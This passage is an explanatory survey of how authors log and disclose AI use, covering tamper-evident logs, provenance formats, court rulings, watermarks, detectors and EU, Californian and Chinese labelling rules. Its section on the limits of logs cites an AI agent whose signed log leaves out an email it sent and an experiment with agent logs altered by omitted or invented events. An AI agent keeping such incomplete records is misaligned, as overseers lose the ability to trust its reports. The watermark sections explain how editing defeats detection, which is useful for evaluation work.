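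Software can fill in most of the other rows. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes Reactant, a tool that lets authors type instructions to an AI agent, such as "shorten", inside the document. Reactant saves the exact instruction, the text before and after, and, where available, the model's name. It marks any change made outside the tool as "unbound", because the author might have typed it or pasted it from another chatbot. The introduction to Xiao's own paper went through 62 recorded versions, of which 38 came from AI requests and 23 were unbound. Even a careful user therefore left the source of more than a third of the versions unrecorded.

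Log entries are best made when the AI use happens. A word processor's version history is a weak substitute. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) considered Google Docs and Microsoft Word for a study of editing, but found that both save versions at fixed intervals and so lose many edits. Version history also doesn't include what an author typed into a chatbot in another window.

An author can leave spell-checking and formatting out of the log unless a rule requires them. Keystrokes can be left out too, since no rule described so far requires them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for AI agents that omits the model's written reasoning, partly because AI companies may forbid customers to record it. An author should log abandoned attempts if they could have changed the result. If the engineer sorted the reports three times and kept the version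 with the least corrosion, a reader would want to know about the other two.

For most authors, a spreadsheet and a folder of saved outputs will do. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a paper drafted with Claude, has an appendix that names the models, explains how separate conversations drafted the sections, and describes the records behind them. Few readers will need that much detail, but the author can answer almost any question about how the paper was written.

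### Making later changes visible

Readers have no reason to trust a spreadsheet that its author could have rewritten without anyone noticing. Four techniques, usually combined, make rewriting detectable.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. The common method, SHA-256, gives 32 bytes for a file of any size. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. A reader who has the hash can therefore confirm that a file is unchanged.

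In a **chain**, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. But a person who controls the whole log can alter entry 40 and then recalculate the hashes in all later entries.

An author makes a **digital signature** with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of that private key signed exactly this text. But the author could have rewritten the log before signing it.

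A **trusted timestamp** makes later changes to the log detectable. The author sends the latest hash, but not the log itself, to an independent service, which signs the hash together with the date and time. If the author later changes an entry from before that date, the recalculated hash will not match the signed one. An author could still keep two logs, timestamp both and produce the more flattering one. Publishing every hash in one public place, under one identity, would expose the second log.

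Bindschaedler and colleagues combined hashes and chains with a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, instead of a timestamping service. In tests on simulated work, their system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different readers different histories. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per entry, and publishing the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries, amounts too small to be an obstacle. The researchers think a blockchain is worth using when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party. A journal or a court could name an acceptable timestamping service, which would be easier for authors.

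### Proving one entry among a thousand

With a simple chain, a reader who wants to check entry 40 against the latest hash also needs every later entry. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The author timestamps the root.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a standard for publicly logging the certificates that identify websites, give an example with seven entries. Here the numbers are entries and the letters are hashes:

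```
              root
            /      \
          k          l
        /   \      /   \
       g     h    i     |
      / \   / \  / \    |
     a   b c   d e  f   j
     1   2 3   4 5  6   7
```

To prove that entry 4 is genuine, the author sends the entry itself and the hashes c, g and l. The reader hashes entry 4 to get d, combines c and d to get h, combines g and h to get k, and combines k and l to get the root. If the result matches the timestamped root, entry 4 was in the log when the author timestamped it and has not changed since. The reader has not seen any other entry.

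Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A hash tree with ten levels holds up to 1,024 entries, so an author with 1,000 entries needs at most ten hashes to prove that any one of them is in the log. At 32 bytes each, ten hashes take up 320 bytes. A log of a million entries would need 20 hashes.

Hashing each log entry makes selective disclosure possible, which means showing a reader part of a record in a way that proves the part is genuine. A reader could guess a short entry such as "ChatGPT, fix grammar", hash the guess and compare it with the logged hash, so the software should add a random string to every entry before hashing it. The software should also keep the contents in a separate encrypted store. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, each entry has its own key, and an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys.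 They acknowledge that this protects the other entries only if the audit is cooperative. A court that compelled the author to hand over the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

Selective disclosure can also mislead. An engineer who ran the sorting three times could prove that the third run is genuine and not mention the first two. One solution is to leave the tool name and time of every entry readable and hide only the contents. A reader would then see all three runs and could ask for the contents of the other two.

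### Standard formats: PROV and C2PA

Logs are easier to exchange if different programs describe the same events in the same way. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a vocabulary for doing this. It has three main categories: entities, such as files; activities, such as sorting the reports; and agents, the people, organisations or software responsible. The log records how these are linked, so the table of leak causes "was generated by" the sorting, which "used" the repair reports and "was associated with" the engineer. PROV doesn't make later changes to a log detectable, so its users still need hashes and timestamps. It is most useful when several organisations have to combine their logs, and a lone author gains little from it.

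The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, designed a format for records that travel with a file. In its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, statements about a file are called assertions. Software bundles the assertions into a claim and signs it, and the whole package is called a manifest. The format is best known for its use in photographs and video, which have room for a manifest in the file.

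Plain text has no built-in place for a manifest. According to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 of the C2PA specification allows software to append the manifest to the text as invisible characters, put it in a visible block in a comment or header, or attach it to a web page's code. Encypher wrote the text specification and sells related services. C2PA also allows authors to store a manifest in a separate repository.

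Using invisible characters this way is controversial. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, wrote to the committee behind Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, that the method breaks Unicode's rules for those characters. They suspected that the EU AI Act, which requires AI companies to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, was adding urgency. They also reported that Microsoft would argue against enforcing the requirement for plain text.

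The invisible manifest sits at the end of the text, so a lawyer who copies one paragraph into a brief leaves the manifest behind, and a printed copy doesn't include it. For court papers and manuscripts, it is safer to keep the manifest in a separate file and submit it with the document's hash.

### One log, three statements

The engineer's log might contain five entries by the time the study is finished. The gas company files the study with the Ontario Energy Board. The engineer publishes it in an Elsevier journal, then relies on its table of causes in an expert report for an insurance dispute in London. The last column follows the Civil Justice Council's October recommendation.

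| Log entry | Ontario Energy Board | Journal | Expert report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claude sorts 2,600 reports by cause | Disclose | Methods section | Disclose, with the instructions and output |
| 2. The engineer re-sorts 150 by hand, and four differ | Give as the check | Methods section | Give as the check |
| 3. ChatGPT drafts paragraphs 12 to 18 from the engineer's notes | Disclose | Declaration | Leave out, if the report does not reuse them |
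| 4. The engineer compares those paragraphs with the notes and corrects a date | Give as the check | Keep in case the editor asks | Leave out |
| 5. ChatGPT suggests eight studies, and the engineer finds and reads seven | Probably leave out | Declaration | Probably leave out |

The three statements might then read as follows (the wording is an illustration):

> **To the board:** Claude sorted the repair reports in Table 2, and ChatGPT drafted paragraphs 12 to 18. Without using generative AI, I compared those paragraphs with my notes and re-sorted a random 150 of the 2,600 reports. I corrected the four that Claude had sorted differently.

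> **In the journal's methods section:** We used Claude Opus 4.8 on 3 August 2026 to sort 2,600 repair reports by cause of leak. One author re-sorted a random 150 by hand and disagreed with the model on four.

> **To the court:** Section 3 relies on a table that Claude Opus 4.8 produced. Appendix C contains my instructions, the reports, the full output and my check of 150 reports, four of which the model had sorted wrongly. I wrote the text of this report without AI.

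Writing from the log also prevents overclaiming. An engineer relying on memory might have written "I verified Table 2" to meet Ontario's verification rule, but the log shows a check of only 150 rows. If those are typical, about 65 of the other 2,450 are wrong, so the engineer should ask the board whether a sample is enough. Using one log also helps keep the three statements consistent, which those in the liver-injury study were not.

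### What a log cannot prove

A log can't prove that nothing happened outside it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a company whose AI agent keeps a signed, chained log of the emails it sends. The log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server recorded four from the agent's account. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers tampered with AI agents' logs by omitting or inventing events. A hash chain over the agent's own log caught none of the 28 changes, while a log kept outside the agent's software caught all 28.

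This matters most for declarations of non-use. An author's own log can't prove a statement such as "we did not use AI to interpret the results", though a single entry can disprove it. Zhao argues that a claim can be checked only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them. The engineer could say, for example, that nobody used the company's AI account on the leak data between 3 and 28 August except to sort the reports. The AI provider's usage records could then confirm or refute this, but they would not cover a chatbot on someone's own phone.

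A log also can't prove that a person checked. A dishonest engineer could type "Re-sorted 150 by hand" in a few seconds. The entry is more convincing if the log includes the engineer's own sorting, with its four disagreements, because someone who never opened the forms would have had to invent those disagreements. A signature or a click on "approve" is weaker evidence, and Zhao points out that it doesn't show what the person understood.

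A log doesn't make the content true, and a fabricated citation can have a hash and a timestamp. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that a valid signature doesn't even establish that the recorded history is true or complete. Xiao calls a record "verified" when the edits the agent reported match the saved versions, which doesn't show that the agent understood the request or wrote correct text.

Hardware can make some entries harder to fake. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running the model in a sealed part of a processor that signs a record of what it ran. An outside party could then confirm that the approved model, scoring criteria and prompt produced the output from the applicant's submitted file. An applicant who thought the score was unfair would still have to argue that separately.

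### How well writing-history tools work

Several products record how a person writes a document, mostly for schools and universities. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the tool of the same name with seven others, including Grammarly Authorship and Turnitin Clarity. All seven can replay the writing, and six record copying and pasting. Only Grammarly and Turnitin record AI assistance, which courts and journals ask about, and none of the seven signs its report so that a reader can detect later changes. A competitor compiled these ratings from public product information, but the gaps are large enough to matter.

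Humanly issues a signed certificate with a replay and statistics on how much of the text the writer typed, pasted or produced with AI. Zhu and colleagues had 30 people read such certificates and rate how fair and trustworthy they were, and the average rating was 4.36 out of 5. Nobody tested whether the readers drew correct conclusions from the certificates, and a certificate that readers trust too much could be worse than none.

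The same team tested software that tries to tell human typing from an AI agent operating the keyboard. It correctly identified 17 of 20 documents that an agent had typed and wrongly flagged none of the 17 that people had typed. But software that wrongly flagged one in ten human-typed documents would still flag none of 17 about one time in six. The test also covered only agents working inside Humanly. Zhu and colleagues say that a certificate can't rule out that a person retyped a chatbot's answer from another screen.

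Evidence about tools for professional authors is even thinner. Three of Xiao's colleagues used Reactant for four months. One of them found a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student and traced it to a vague instruction that had also led the agent to change another file. The record was useful, but a trial with three volunteers who knew the developer can't show how well the tool would work in a busy law firm.

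### Logs as evidence against their keeper

A good log is also a detailed account of an author's doubts and mistakes. Two protections in American law may keep an opponent from seeing it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers about legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation.

In February 2026, two federal courts reached different results in cases about chatbot use. In *United States v. Heppner*, the target of a securities-fraud investigation had used Claude, without his lawyers' direction, to prepare 31 documents on his possible defences. Federal agents seized them, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* explains that the court let prosecutors inspect the documents. Attorney-client privilege did not cover them because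 Claude is not a lawyer, and the privacy policy allowed the platform to train on what users typed and share it with third parties, including the government. The documents were not work product either, because the defendant had made them on his own initiative.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT prompts and outputs of a woman representing herself, according to Wilson Elser's *Two Federal Courts Chart Seemingly Opposite Paths on Work Product Protection*. The decision is easier to reconcile with *Heppner* than it looks, because she was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who had not asked for the documents. The National Law Review argues that *Heppner* depended on that fact and on the consumer privacy terms, and that changing either would change the analysis.

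A lawyer's log therefore has the best chance of protection if a lawyer directs the work and the firm uses a business account that keeps prompts confidential, though neither case tested that combination. An expert should assume that the other side will read the expert's log, given the ruling that Minerva26 describes. The lawyer and the expert should keep separate logs, so that the log containing the engineer's sorting instructions doesn't also contain the lawyer's notes on the weak points of the case.

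Fear of disclosure may discourage people from keeping logs. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* reported that two federal judges in California advised lawyers to keep every prompt they used for court filings. Maura Grossman, a law professor, predicted that lawyers would respond "Infringes on work product, don't use it." But an author who keeps no log may leave just as much evidence. Heppner's documents were on his own devices, and an AI provider may keep copies of conversations. The author loses only the record of the checks, which is the part of a log most likely to help.

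Prompts can also expose other people's confidential information, and a log that copies every prompt creates a second place from which it can leak. Smith (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery*, a post for the litigation-software company Everlaw, describes a ruling that parties may not upload confidential material to an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on it. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (2026), Smith describes an order that banned the use of "open-loop" tools, which do not keep data inside a closed system, on any documents the parties had exchanged.

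Logging a reference to a confidential file, with its hash, is better than pasting in its contents. The author can then delete a patient's record when the law requires it without breaking the log's hash chain, which depends only on the hash. Once a lawsuit is likely, though, deleting anything relevant could be misconduct.

Employers can also use logs to monitor staff. Humanly records typing, pasting and when a writer leaves the window, which made some of the writers who tested it uneasy. Zhu and colleagues want writers to know what the software records, who can see it and for how long. An employer that needs only to disclose AI use has little reason to record more than the AI requests and the checks. People who feel watched may also move their AI use to their own phones, where it won't be logged.

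### California's AI-written police reports

California has turned a log into a legal duty for one kind of document. Some police departments use software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. Senate Bill 524, which passed in 2025, added California's *Penal Code section 13663*, and it requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy with these terms:

| Part | What the law requires |
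|---|---|
| Label | The report identifies each AI program and states: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." |
| Signature | The officer who prepared the report verifies that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct |
| First draft | The agency keeps the first draft that the AI produced for as long as it keeps the report |
| Audit trail | For the same period, the agency keeps a record of who used the AI and which video and audio recordings it used |

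The label is deliberately short and nearly useless on its own, because a report with one AI-written paragraph has the same wording on its label as one written entirely by AI. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported the bill, argued that keeping the first draft as well would help defence lawyers and judges see which parts the AI wrote and which the officer wrote.

Suppose a witness on a recording says "I think he had something in his hand", and the final report reads "The suspect was holding a knife" (an invented example). If the AI's first draft also mentions a knife, the AI made the error and the officer missed it. If the draft reads "something in his hand", the officer added the knife and should be able to explain why. Without the first draft, a defence lawyer could see that the report was wrong but not whether the AI or the officer had introduced the error. The lawyer can't quote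 the draft as the officer's account, though, because under the law only the signed report counts as the officer's statement.

The law also bars the software company from selling or sharing the recordings except for the agency's purposes or under a court order, but the company may use them to fix problems and improve the system. That permission is broad enough to matter to a victim whose interview was recorded.

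The required record is less detailed than the engineer's and can omit the software version, the officer's instructions and the name of anyone else who edited the draft. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the Assembly narrowed the audit trail before the final vote. The law defines AI to include systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an officer who pastes typed notes into a general chatbot. It might also not have covered the officer in *R v Gibson*, who uploaded an interview transcript to Copilot.

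The section doesn't give defendants a right to see the first draft, so they have to rely on the ordinary rules for obtaining evidence. It also doesn't require any protection against tampering, even though the agency that keeps the draft may be the one a defendant accuses of altering it. An agency could fix this cheaply by having the software send a hash of each first draft to an outside timestamping service as soon as the draft is produced.

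## What watermarks and text detectors can and cannot prove

A log of AI use is reliable only if the person keeping it is honest. Watermarks and detectors work on the finished text, so in principle a judge or an editor could use them without the author's cooperation. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model puts into its text so that software can later recognise it. A detector is software that estimates whether text came from an AI without relying on a watermark. Both can give a reader some reason to think that a model chose the words, but they cannot establish whether the author broke a rule or whether the document is accurate.

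### How a watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" or "grey" would suit readers equally well. A watermark uses a secret key to make choices like this, so that anyone with the key can later check whether the words fit the key.

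The "green list" method, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, is the easiest to follow:

1. The software uses the previous token to set the starting point of a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. A different previous token produces a different division.
3. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, then picks a token in the usual way.

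To test a text, someone who knows the rule repeats the first two steps for every token and counts the green ones, without needing the model. A person who writes without knowing the rule will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far the count is from chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of those tokens on the green list, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on that list. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens above what chance would give. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in that number.

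Suppose a text has 400 words, each counting as one token, and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. Unmarked text of that length would average 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 8.7. If 140 words are green, the z-score is 40 divided by 8.7, or 4.6. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about three times in 100,000, so this text would count as watermarked.

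If an editor rewrites half of the text, the 200 untouched words still include about 70 green ones, and the 200 new words include about 50 by chance. With 120 green words in total, z falls to 2.3 and the test does not detect the watermark, although a model wrote half the text. Short texts are also hard to detect. A 100-word extract from the original, with 35 green words, has a z of 2.3 too. With a watermark of this strength, a text needs at least 300 words to reach the threshold.

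A watermark also depends on the model having a choice of words. The word after "Barack" is almost always "Obama", so raising the scores of other words changes almost nothing. Using a stronger watermark than the one in this example, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token passages. Most of the passages they missed were predictable, such as those the model had memorised. A brief that quotes statutes at length, or a methods section full of stock phrases, would probably carry a weak watermark too.

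### Which models mark their text

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, the most widely used method, in Nature in 2024. The model draws several candidates for the next token, and a knockout tournament picks one using scores computed from the key and the four preceding tokens, instead of one. According to Nature Asia, one mode preserves text quality and another gives up a little quality for a stronger mark. Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in the first mode.

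In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found text watermarking at Google but not at Anthropic or OpenAI. That has since changed because of European law.

| Company | Text it marks | Who can test for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's | Approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, as of November 2025 |
| Anthropic | That of 19 Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and independent researchers |
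| OpenAI | ChatGPT's and Codex's in the EU, and that of API customers anywhere who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

The Anthropic row comes from Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which adds that six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings for how the model picks words. The OpenAI row comes from Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. OpenAI began rolling out its own method, textGrain, in October 2026.

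The last column matters most to courts and journals. Anthropic's examples of eligible organisations include law enforcement and schools but not courts or publishers. An editor with access to every company's test would still have to run each one separately, because each company has its own key. The tests would also reveal nothing about text from models without a watermark. A study that the European Commission (2026) published in May assessed text-marking techniques on five criteria, including interoperability, meaning one way to detect every company's marks. It called the existing techniques promising, with reservations.

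Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company watermarks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to do this for Claude using only prompts and answers. A published test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 across ten configurations, although Anthropic states that the model is marked. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable 5.1 that was absent from two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. But Fable 5.1 had refused 44% of the requests, more often under some test conditions than others, so the result was inconclusive under the plan Desyatirikov had set in advance. After Anthropic marked the other two models, one of them showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the test had detected a real watermark.

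### How often watermark tests are wrong

A test can miss a watermark or flag text that has none. OpenAI reports that its test, when set to flag 1% of unmarked text, found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) and 95% of passages of 400 tokens. Rijo reports that the test did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words, and that detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. A co-author who revises a draft thoroughly could easily change that many.

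Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, explain part of this mathematically. For a text of *n* tokens, they assume that the share of positions that keep the watermark after editing shrinks in proportion to *n*^−*p*, and that the probability of the model choosing a token other than its most likely one shrinks in proportion to *n*^−*q*. A larger *p* therefore means heavier editing, and a larger *q* means more predictable text. Two earlier methods remain detectable as long as 2*p* + *q* is below 1, while the basic form of textGrain is detectable only when *p* + *q* is below ½. With *p* = ¼ and *q* = ⅓, for example, only the older watermarks are detectable. These limits describe the trend as texts get longer, so they don't give an error rate for any particular document.

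False positives, where a detector reports a watermark in human text, are more worrying because they can lead to false accusations. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that advertised false positive rates are often too low. One reason is that the usual guarantee averages over all possible keys, while a company picks a single key and uses it for everything. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average is 1%, as advertised, but a company that picked a bad key would wrongly flag 10% of human text for as long as it used that key.

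Some watermark keys wrongly flag too much unmarked text because people reuse the same phrases. If a green-list key happens to put common word pairs on the list, ordinary writing will contain too many green words. Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each method. On the worst collection of texts, 14.7% of green-list keys and 4.5% of textGrain keys wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of unmarked text, against an advertised 1%.

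SynthID-Text's main test has no theoretical threshold, so the operator sets one using a sample of unmarked text. The threshold holds for similar text but can fail badly on other kinds. After setting it with ordinary web pages, Dao and colleagues found that the test wrongly flagged more than a third of unmarked Python code on average. Almost every watermark key failed on about half of their text collections, and almost none failed on the others. The error rate also rose as the unmarked text being tested got newer than the sample.

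These results are limited because the researchers had to rebuild textGrain from OpenAI's technical report and assumed that companies use the version of the SynthID test featured in Google's paper. Computer code is also quite different from a witness statement. But the results suggest that nobody should assume a 1% error rate for legal or medical writing without testing on that kind of writing.

A stricter threshold solves the problem for most methods. To keep errors below 1%, the researchers flag a text only if unmarked text would produce such a strong signal 0.0025% of the time. With that threshold, no key they tested had an error rate above 1.5%. For most methods, the stricter threshold only slightly reduced detection of watermarked passages of 1,000 tokens, but it reduced detection more on short ones. It doesn't fix the main SynthID test, whose thresholds depend on the sample.

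The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had published no error rates for its detection test. Without them, a party in a US federal court who offered a detection result as evidence would have trouble showing that it was reliable, because Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to come from reliable methods.

### What a mark shows about the author

Even a perfectly accurate test could show only that a model chose some of the words. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's draft, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. If it translates the draft, it chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release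 could be marked as AI even if a company used Claude just to clean up, translate or format it. By Anthropic's account, that is true of translation but much less so of light cleanup.

The mark therefore doesn't match the distinctions readers care about. Suppose a researcher in Madrid does a study without AI, writes it up in Spanish and has Claude translate it. The whole translated paper carries the mark. Another researcher has Claude sort the data, interpret the results and suggest the conclusion, then writes the text without AI. That paper carries no mark, although a journal, an opposing expert or the FDA would care far more about this use of AI than about the translation.

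| What the reader wants to know | What a mark adds | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does this case exist? | Nothing | An official source |
| Are these the witness's own words? | A reason to ask | The recording or notes of the interview |
| Did the model miss any liver injuries? | Nothing | A test on records the model did not flag |
| Did the author have the idea? | Almost nothing | A log, or the author's signed account |
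| Did the author break the disclosure rule? | A reason to ask | The rule, and the author's answer |

A watermark is most useful for challenging a declaration that AI wasn't used. Witnesses in New South Wales must state that nobody used generative AI to produce or rephrase their evidence. A watermark would cast doubt on that statement but wouldn't disprove it, since AI translation also leaves a mark and Practice Note SC Gen 23 allows translation. The lack of a mark proves even less. Anthropic lists heavy editing, short passages, mixing with other writing and unsupported models among the reasons why text from Claude may have no detectable mark.

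### How detectors work, and whom they accuse

Companies such as Pangram and GPTZero sell detectors that need no watermark key. They train software on labelled examples to tell human writing from AI writing. Other detectors use a language model's own output to judge a text, without training on examples. Detectors rely on signs such as the word "quietly", which Anthropic says AI models seem to overuse. These signs are present whether or not a model's developer watermarks its text, so a detector can cover models that a watermark test cannot.

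Detectors come with no guaranteed limit on how often they will wrongly flag human writing. Their makers measure the error rate on a test collection, and it may be much higher on other kinds of writing. Dao and colleagues note that in GPTZero's own report, false alarms were most frequent on short documents. Pangram reports that its software flagged some peer reviews that people had written and then polished with AI. Those flags would be correct at a conference that bans AI from reviews, but errors at one that allows polishing. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it was not accurate enough.

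Some writers are also more likely to be accused than others. Dao and colleagues cite evidence that early detectors were much more likely to flag an essay if its author had learned English as a second language. An overall error rate can hide this difference. Suppose a journal receives 5,000 manuscripts written without AI, 1,000 of them by authors writing in a second language. If a detector wrongly flags 4% of those 1,000 and 0.25% of the rest, it makes 50 mistakes, an overall rate of 1%. But 40 of those mistakes affect second-language writers, who are a fifth of the authors.

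Watermarks could also harm non-native English speakers, who have more reason to use AI for translation and editing. A reader who treats every mark as suspicious will suspect them more often, even though watermarking doesn't falsely flag their own writing as AI. The Future of Life Institute recorded that OpenAI had held back from watermarking its text partly because of the stigma for non-native speakers.

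The proportion of documents that contain AI text also affects how far a reader can trust a flag. Suppose a court ran a detector on 1,000 witness statements, 20 of them written by AI. At the rates unslop gives for its own detector, which catches 85% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.4% of human text, it would flag 17 of the 20 AI statements and about four of the 980 human ones, so roughly one flag in five would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the human statements, more than a third of the flags would be wrong. The true rate of wrongly flagged human statements could easily be higher, since a witness's transcribed speech looks little like an academic paper.

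### Screening 10,000 manuscripts

Journals have another problem, because much of the AI use that a tool finds is allowed. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts, and 5,000 of them involved AI use. For 4,500 of these, the publisher's rules required no disclosure. The other 500 broke the rules by not disclosing it. The publisher runs a tool that catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. These figures are invented, but the tool's rates are plausible.

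| | Manuscripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI use that broke the rule | 500 | 400 |
| AI use that needed no disclosure | 4,500 | 3,600 |
| No AI use | 5,000 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,050 |

Only about 10% of the flagged manuscripts broke the rule. An editor who treated a flag as proof of a breach would wrongly accuse 3,650 groups of authors and still miss 100 breaches. Brookings, a US think tank, considers even a 1% false positive rate unlikely to be good enough for education, but here the 50 false positives are a smaller problem than the flagged manuscripts that contained AI text without breaking the rule. Even a perfect tool would flag all 5,000 manuscripts with AI text, and only 10% of them would be breaches.

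The calculation assumes that the tool catches every kind of AI use equally well. If permitted uses are mostly light edits and the tool catches only 20% of them, it flags 1,350 manuscripts, of which about 30% are breaches. That share is higher, but still far too low to support an accusation.

The question a publisher asks its authors matters more than the accuracy of the tool. Suppose the publisher asks on the submission form whether they used AI for anything at all. If the 500 rule-breakers answer no and everyone else answers truthfully, only 450 manuscripts have both a "no" and a flag, and 400 of them, or 89%, are breaches. That share depends heavily on honest answers about trivial uses. If half of the 4,500 authors with permitted uses also answer no, because they thought a few reworded sentences didn't count, 2,250 manuscripts have both a "no" and a flag, and only 18% of them involve a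 breach of the original rule.

An editor could reasonably use a detector's flag to decide which authors to ask about AI use, provided they can respond without being presumed guilty. A log of AI use or earlier drafts would help an author who was wrongly flagged. A fake reference is much stronger grounds for action than a flag, because the editor can show that the source does not exist.

### What European law requires

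Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to mark AI output in a way that software can read. It separately requires those who use AI to publish certain texts to label those texts for human readers.

Under Article 50(2), providers must mark generated text in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Systems are exempt to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. This resembles the Civil Justice Council's line around administrative use, but companies don't have to use the exemption. Anthropic marks all text from its supported models, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users cannot turn the mark off.

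Under Article 50(4), anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. Disclosure isn't required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. CEPA, a European policy think tank, lists politics, public health, security and the economy among the topics covered. According to Barnes & Thornburg, ordinary marketing and one-to-one messages to clients are not automatically covered.

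The dates are as follows:

- **10 June 2026:** the Commission published a final code of practice on how to comply. European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary.
- **20 July 2026:** the Commission published guidelines on Article 50, which DLA Piper (2026) summarises.
- **2 August 2026:** the duties began to apply. Systems already on the market have a transition period for machine-readable marking.

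Anthropic says the code has around 190 signatories. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* reports that the code requires providers to watermark text longer than 200 tokens and to have terms of service that forbid users to remove the watermark. This ban fits poorly with the rules of journals and courts, which expect authors to check and correct chatbot output. An author who does this thoroughly may erase the watermark unintentionally, and it would be odd to treat careful editing as a breach.

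OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. The law requires them anyway, so many important documents will now contain watermarks that readers cannot test and that were added without the writer's request.

The labelling duty will rarely apply to those documents, because briefs and drug applications go to a court or an agency, not to the public. A published journal article or patient summary could be covered, since public health is a matter of public interest. But in the liver-injury example, the journal's editor is responsible for the patient summary's accuracy, so if the editor also reviews it, the exception probably applies and patients would see no label. A drug company that put an unreviewed chatbot summary on its website would have to label it. The exception is reasonable if the review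 is thorough, but readers can't tell whether it was.

### China's labels, and the gap in California

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to build disclosures into AI-generated images, video and audio, but CEPA notes that it leaves out text. China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require two kinds of label and cover text whether or not the topic is of public interest.

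A visible label tells people that AI generated the content. In a text, it can go at the beginning, middle or end. A hidden label in the file's metadata records that the content is AI-generated, identifies the service that produced it and includes a reference number. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

People who post AI-generated content online must declare it, and platforms must check the metadata and add a notice for readers. If the metadata is missing and the user has declared nothing, but the platform finds other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated. This tells readers that the platform is uncertain, which a plain "AI-generated" label would not. Users who need text without a visible label can ask the AI service for it, but the service must first explain that they are then responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record of the request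 for at least six months.

A patient who read an AI-written summary on a Chinese platform would therefore be more likely to learn that AI wrote it than a patient in Europe would. Neither patient could tell from the label whether the summary was right. Both kinds of label are also as easy to lose as a C2PA manifest, since someone who copies a single paragraph may leave them behind.

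## How much disclosure courts, editors and regulators can process

Labels, watermarks, logs and declarations help only if readers have time to use them, and many judges and editors are already short of time for the documents themselves.

### What readers already have to read

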